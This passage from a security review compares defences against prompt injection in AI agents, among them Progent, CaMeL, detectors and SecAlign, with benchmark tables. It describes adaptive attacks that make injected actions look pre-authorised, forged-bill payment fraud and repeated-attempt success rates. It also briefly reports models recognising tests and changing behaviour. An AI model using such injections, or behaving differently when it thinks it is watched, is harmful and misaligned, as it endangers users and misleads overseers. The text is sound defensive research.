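Five defences had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but only Progent remained effective when Ma and colleagues adapted their attacks. Progent checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and can revise them during the task, and ordinary code enforces them. Progent's designers reported that it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

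The model that revises the rules is an obvious target because, as Xiang and colleagues point out, it reads tool results without restriction. Narisetty and colleagues attacked it in June 2026. They wrote injections that presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, hoping that the model would add the action to the rules. They ran the agent and wrote the rules with the same small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and repeated the experiment three times. The average attack success rates were:

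| AgentDojo suite | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent reduced successful attacks about sixfold, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. The workspace suite lowers the mean success rate in all three conditions without testing the defence, because the small model did not follow the injected instructions there even without Progent. Excluding that suite, the mean success rate is about 39% without Progent, 6% with Progent under the standard attack, and 4% with Progent under the adaptive attack.

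The low adaptive figure may be due more to the attack than to Progent. Narisetty and colleagues think making the injection sound routine also made the agent less likely to obey it. They used one attack template and only eight user tasks from each suite, and did not try an attack that uses only tools the rules already allow. They also work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds its own security tools on the same principle as Progent. Ma and colleagues' result is useful support because they used a different model and an attack that improved over several rounds.

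In this test, the defense reduced utility under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Progent also does not track where an argument came from. If its rules allow a payment for the Acme bill without specifying the recipient, it will allow a payment to a forged account number.

### AgentDyn's harder tasks

Fixed benchmarks can exaggerate a defence's utility as well as its security. AgentDojo contains few harmless instructions from outsiders, so an agent whose defence ignores all outside instructions can still complete most tasks. Li and colleagues' AgentDyn benchmark, on which CaMeL completed no tasks, includes at least one helpful outside instruction in every task, such as a shop's request to log in first. Its tasks also take about twice as many steps as AgentDojo's and give the agent more tools.

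Each cell below gives utility without attacks, then attack success:

| Model | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 37.8% | 6.7% / 1.7% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% / 20.6% | 25.0% / 1.6% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% / 11.9% | 13.3% / 0.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% / 11.9% | 3.3% / 0.5% | 0% / 0% |

Progent can revise its rules during a task, so it did better than CaMeL, but it still lost at least half of the undefended agent's utility with every model. Li and colleagues found that it had trouble selecting which of many tools to allow, and that its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked nearly everything useful. They also told all the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so a product that could ask would probably lose less utility.

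Detectors did badly too. With PIGuard, GPT-4o completed only 10% of the tasks, because the detector could not tell helpful instructions from hostile ones.

Meta SecAlign had the best balance, completing 55% of tasks while 9% of attacks succeeded, and Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may be more practical than the other approaches. But they used fixed attacks, and Nasr and colleagues beat the same defence 96% of the time on AgentDojo. A developer who relied on the AgentDyn results alone could choose a defence that gives almost no protection against an attacker who adapts to it.

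### Whether better models make separation unnecessary

Newer models resist planted instructions much better than the older ones in these tests. GPT-5.5, for example, resisted every attack on MultiAgentDojo without any defence. On that evidence alone, a developer could reasonably leave out the separation.

Zero successes in 949 attempts do not mean that the true rate is zero, however. Peters-Gill and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.4%. An attacker with a 0.4% chance per attempt who could make 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

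1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 33%.

The interval also applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark, and an attacker can choose others.

Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for repeated attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The security company Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool targeted the model during coding tasks. The last column shows what the success rate would be if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance:

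| Attempts | Measured attack success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The measured rates rise more slowly, presumably because some of the attacker's goals are much harder to achieve than others. But an attacker who can choose among many goals or victims can stick to the easy ones. Newer models probably have lower rates, but a single-attempt rate is still a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can send another email after each failure.

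Low scores may also reflect models' familiarity with the test. Li and colleagues think developers have probably trained newer models, such as the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, on widely used attack templates. Models can also recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. The audits covered behaviour in general, so they do not show that injection tests are misleading, but they are a reason to be cautious about a perfect score on a well-known benchmark.

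Resisting planted instructions does not protect against a forged bill. A better model might notice that Acme's account number had changed and ask the user about it, but the thief could keep making the forgery more convincing. A policy that accepts account numbers only from a trusted registry would reject the forged number however convincing the bill was.

The objection is more persuasive for agents that cannot do much harm. Microsoft advises developers to skip FIDES if an agent has no privileged tools and the worst outcome is a wrong answer. For an agent that can make payments, better models also weaken the main argument against separation, which is lost utility, because the strongest models lost the least under CaMeL.
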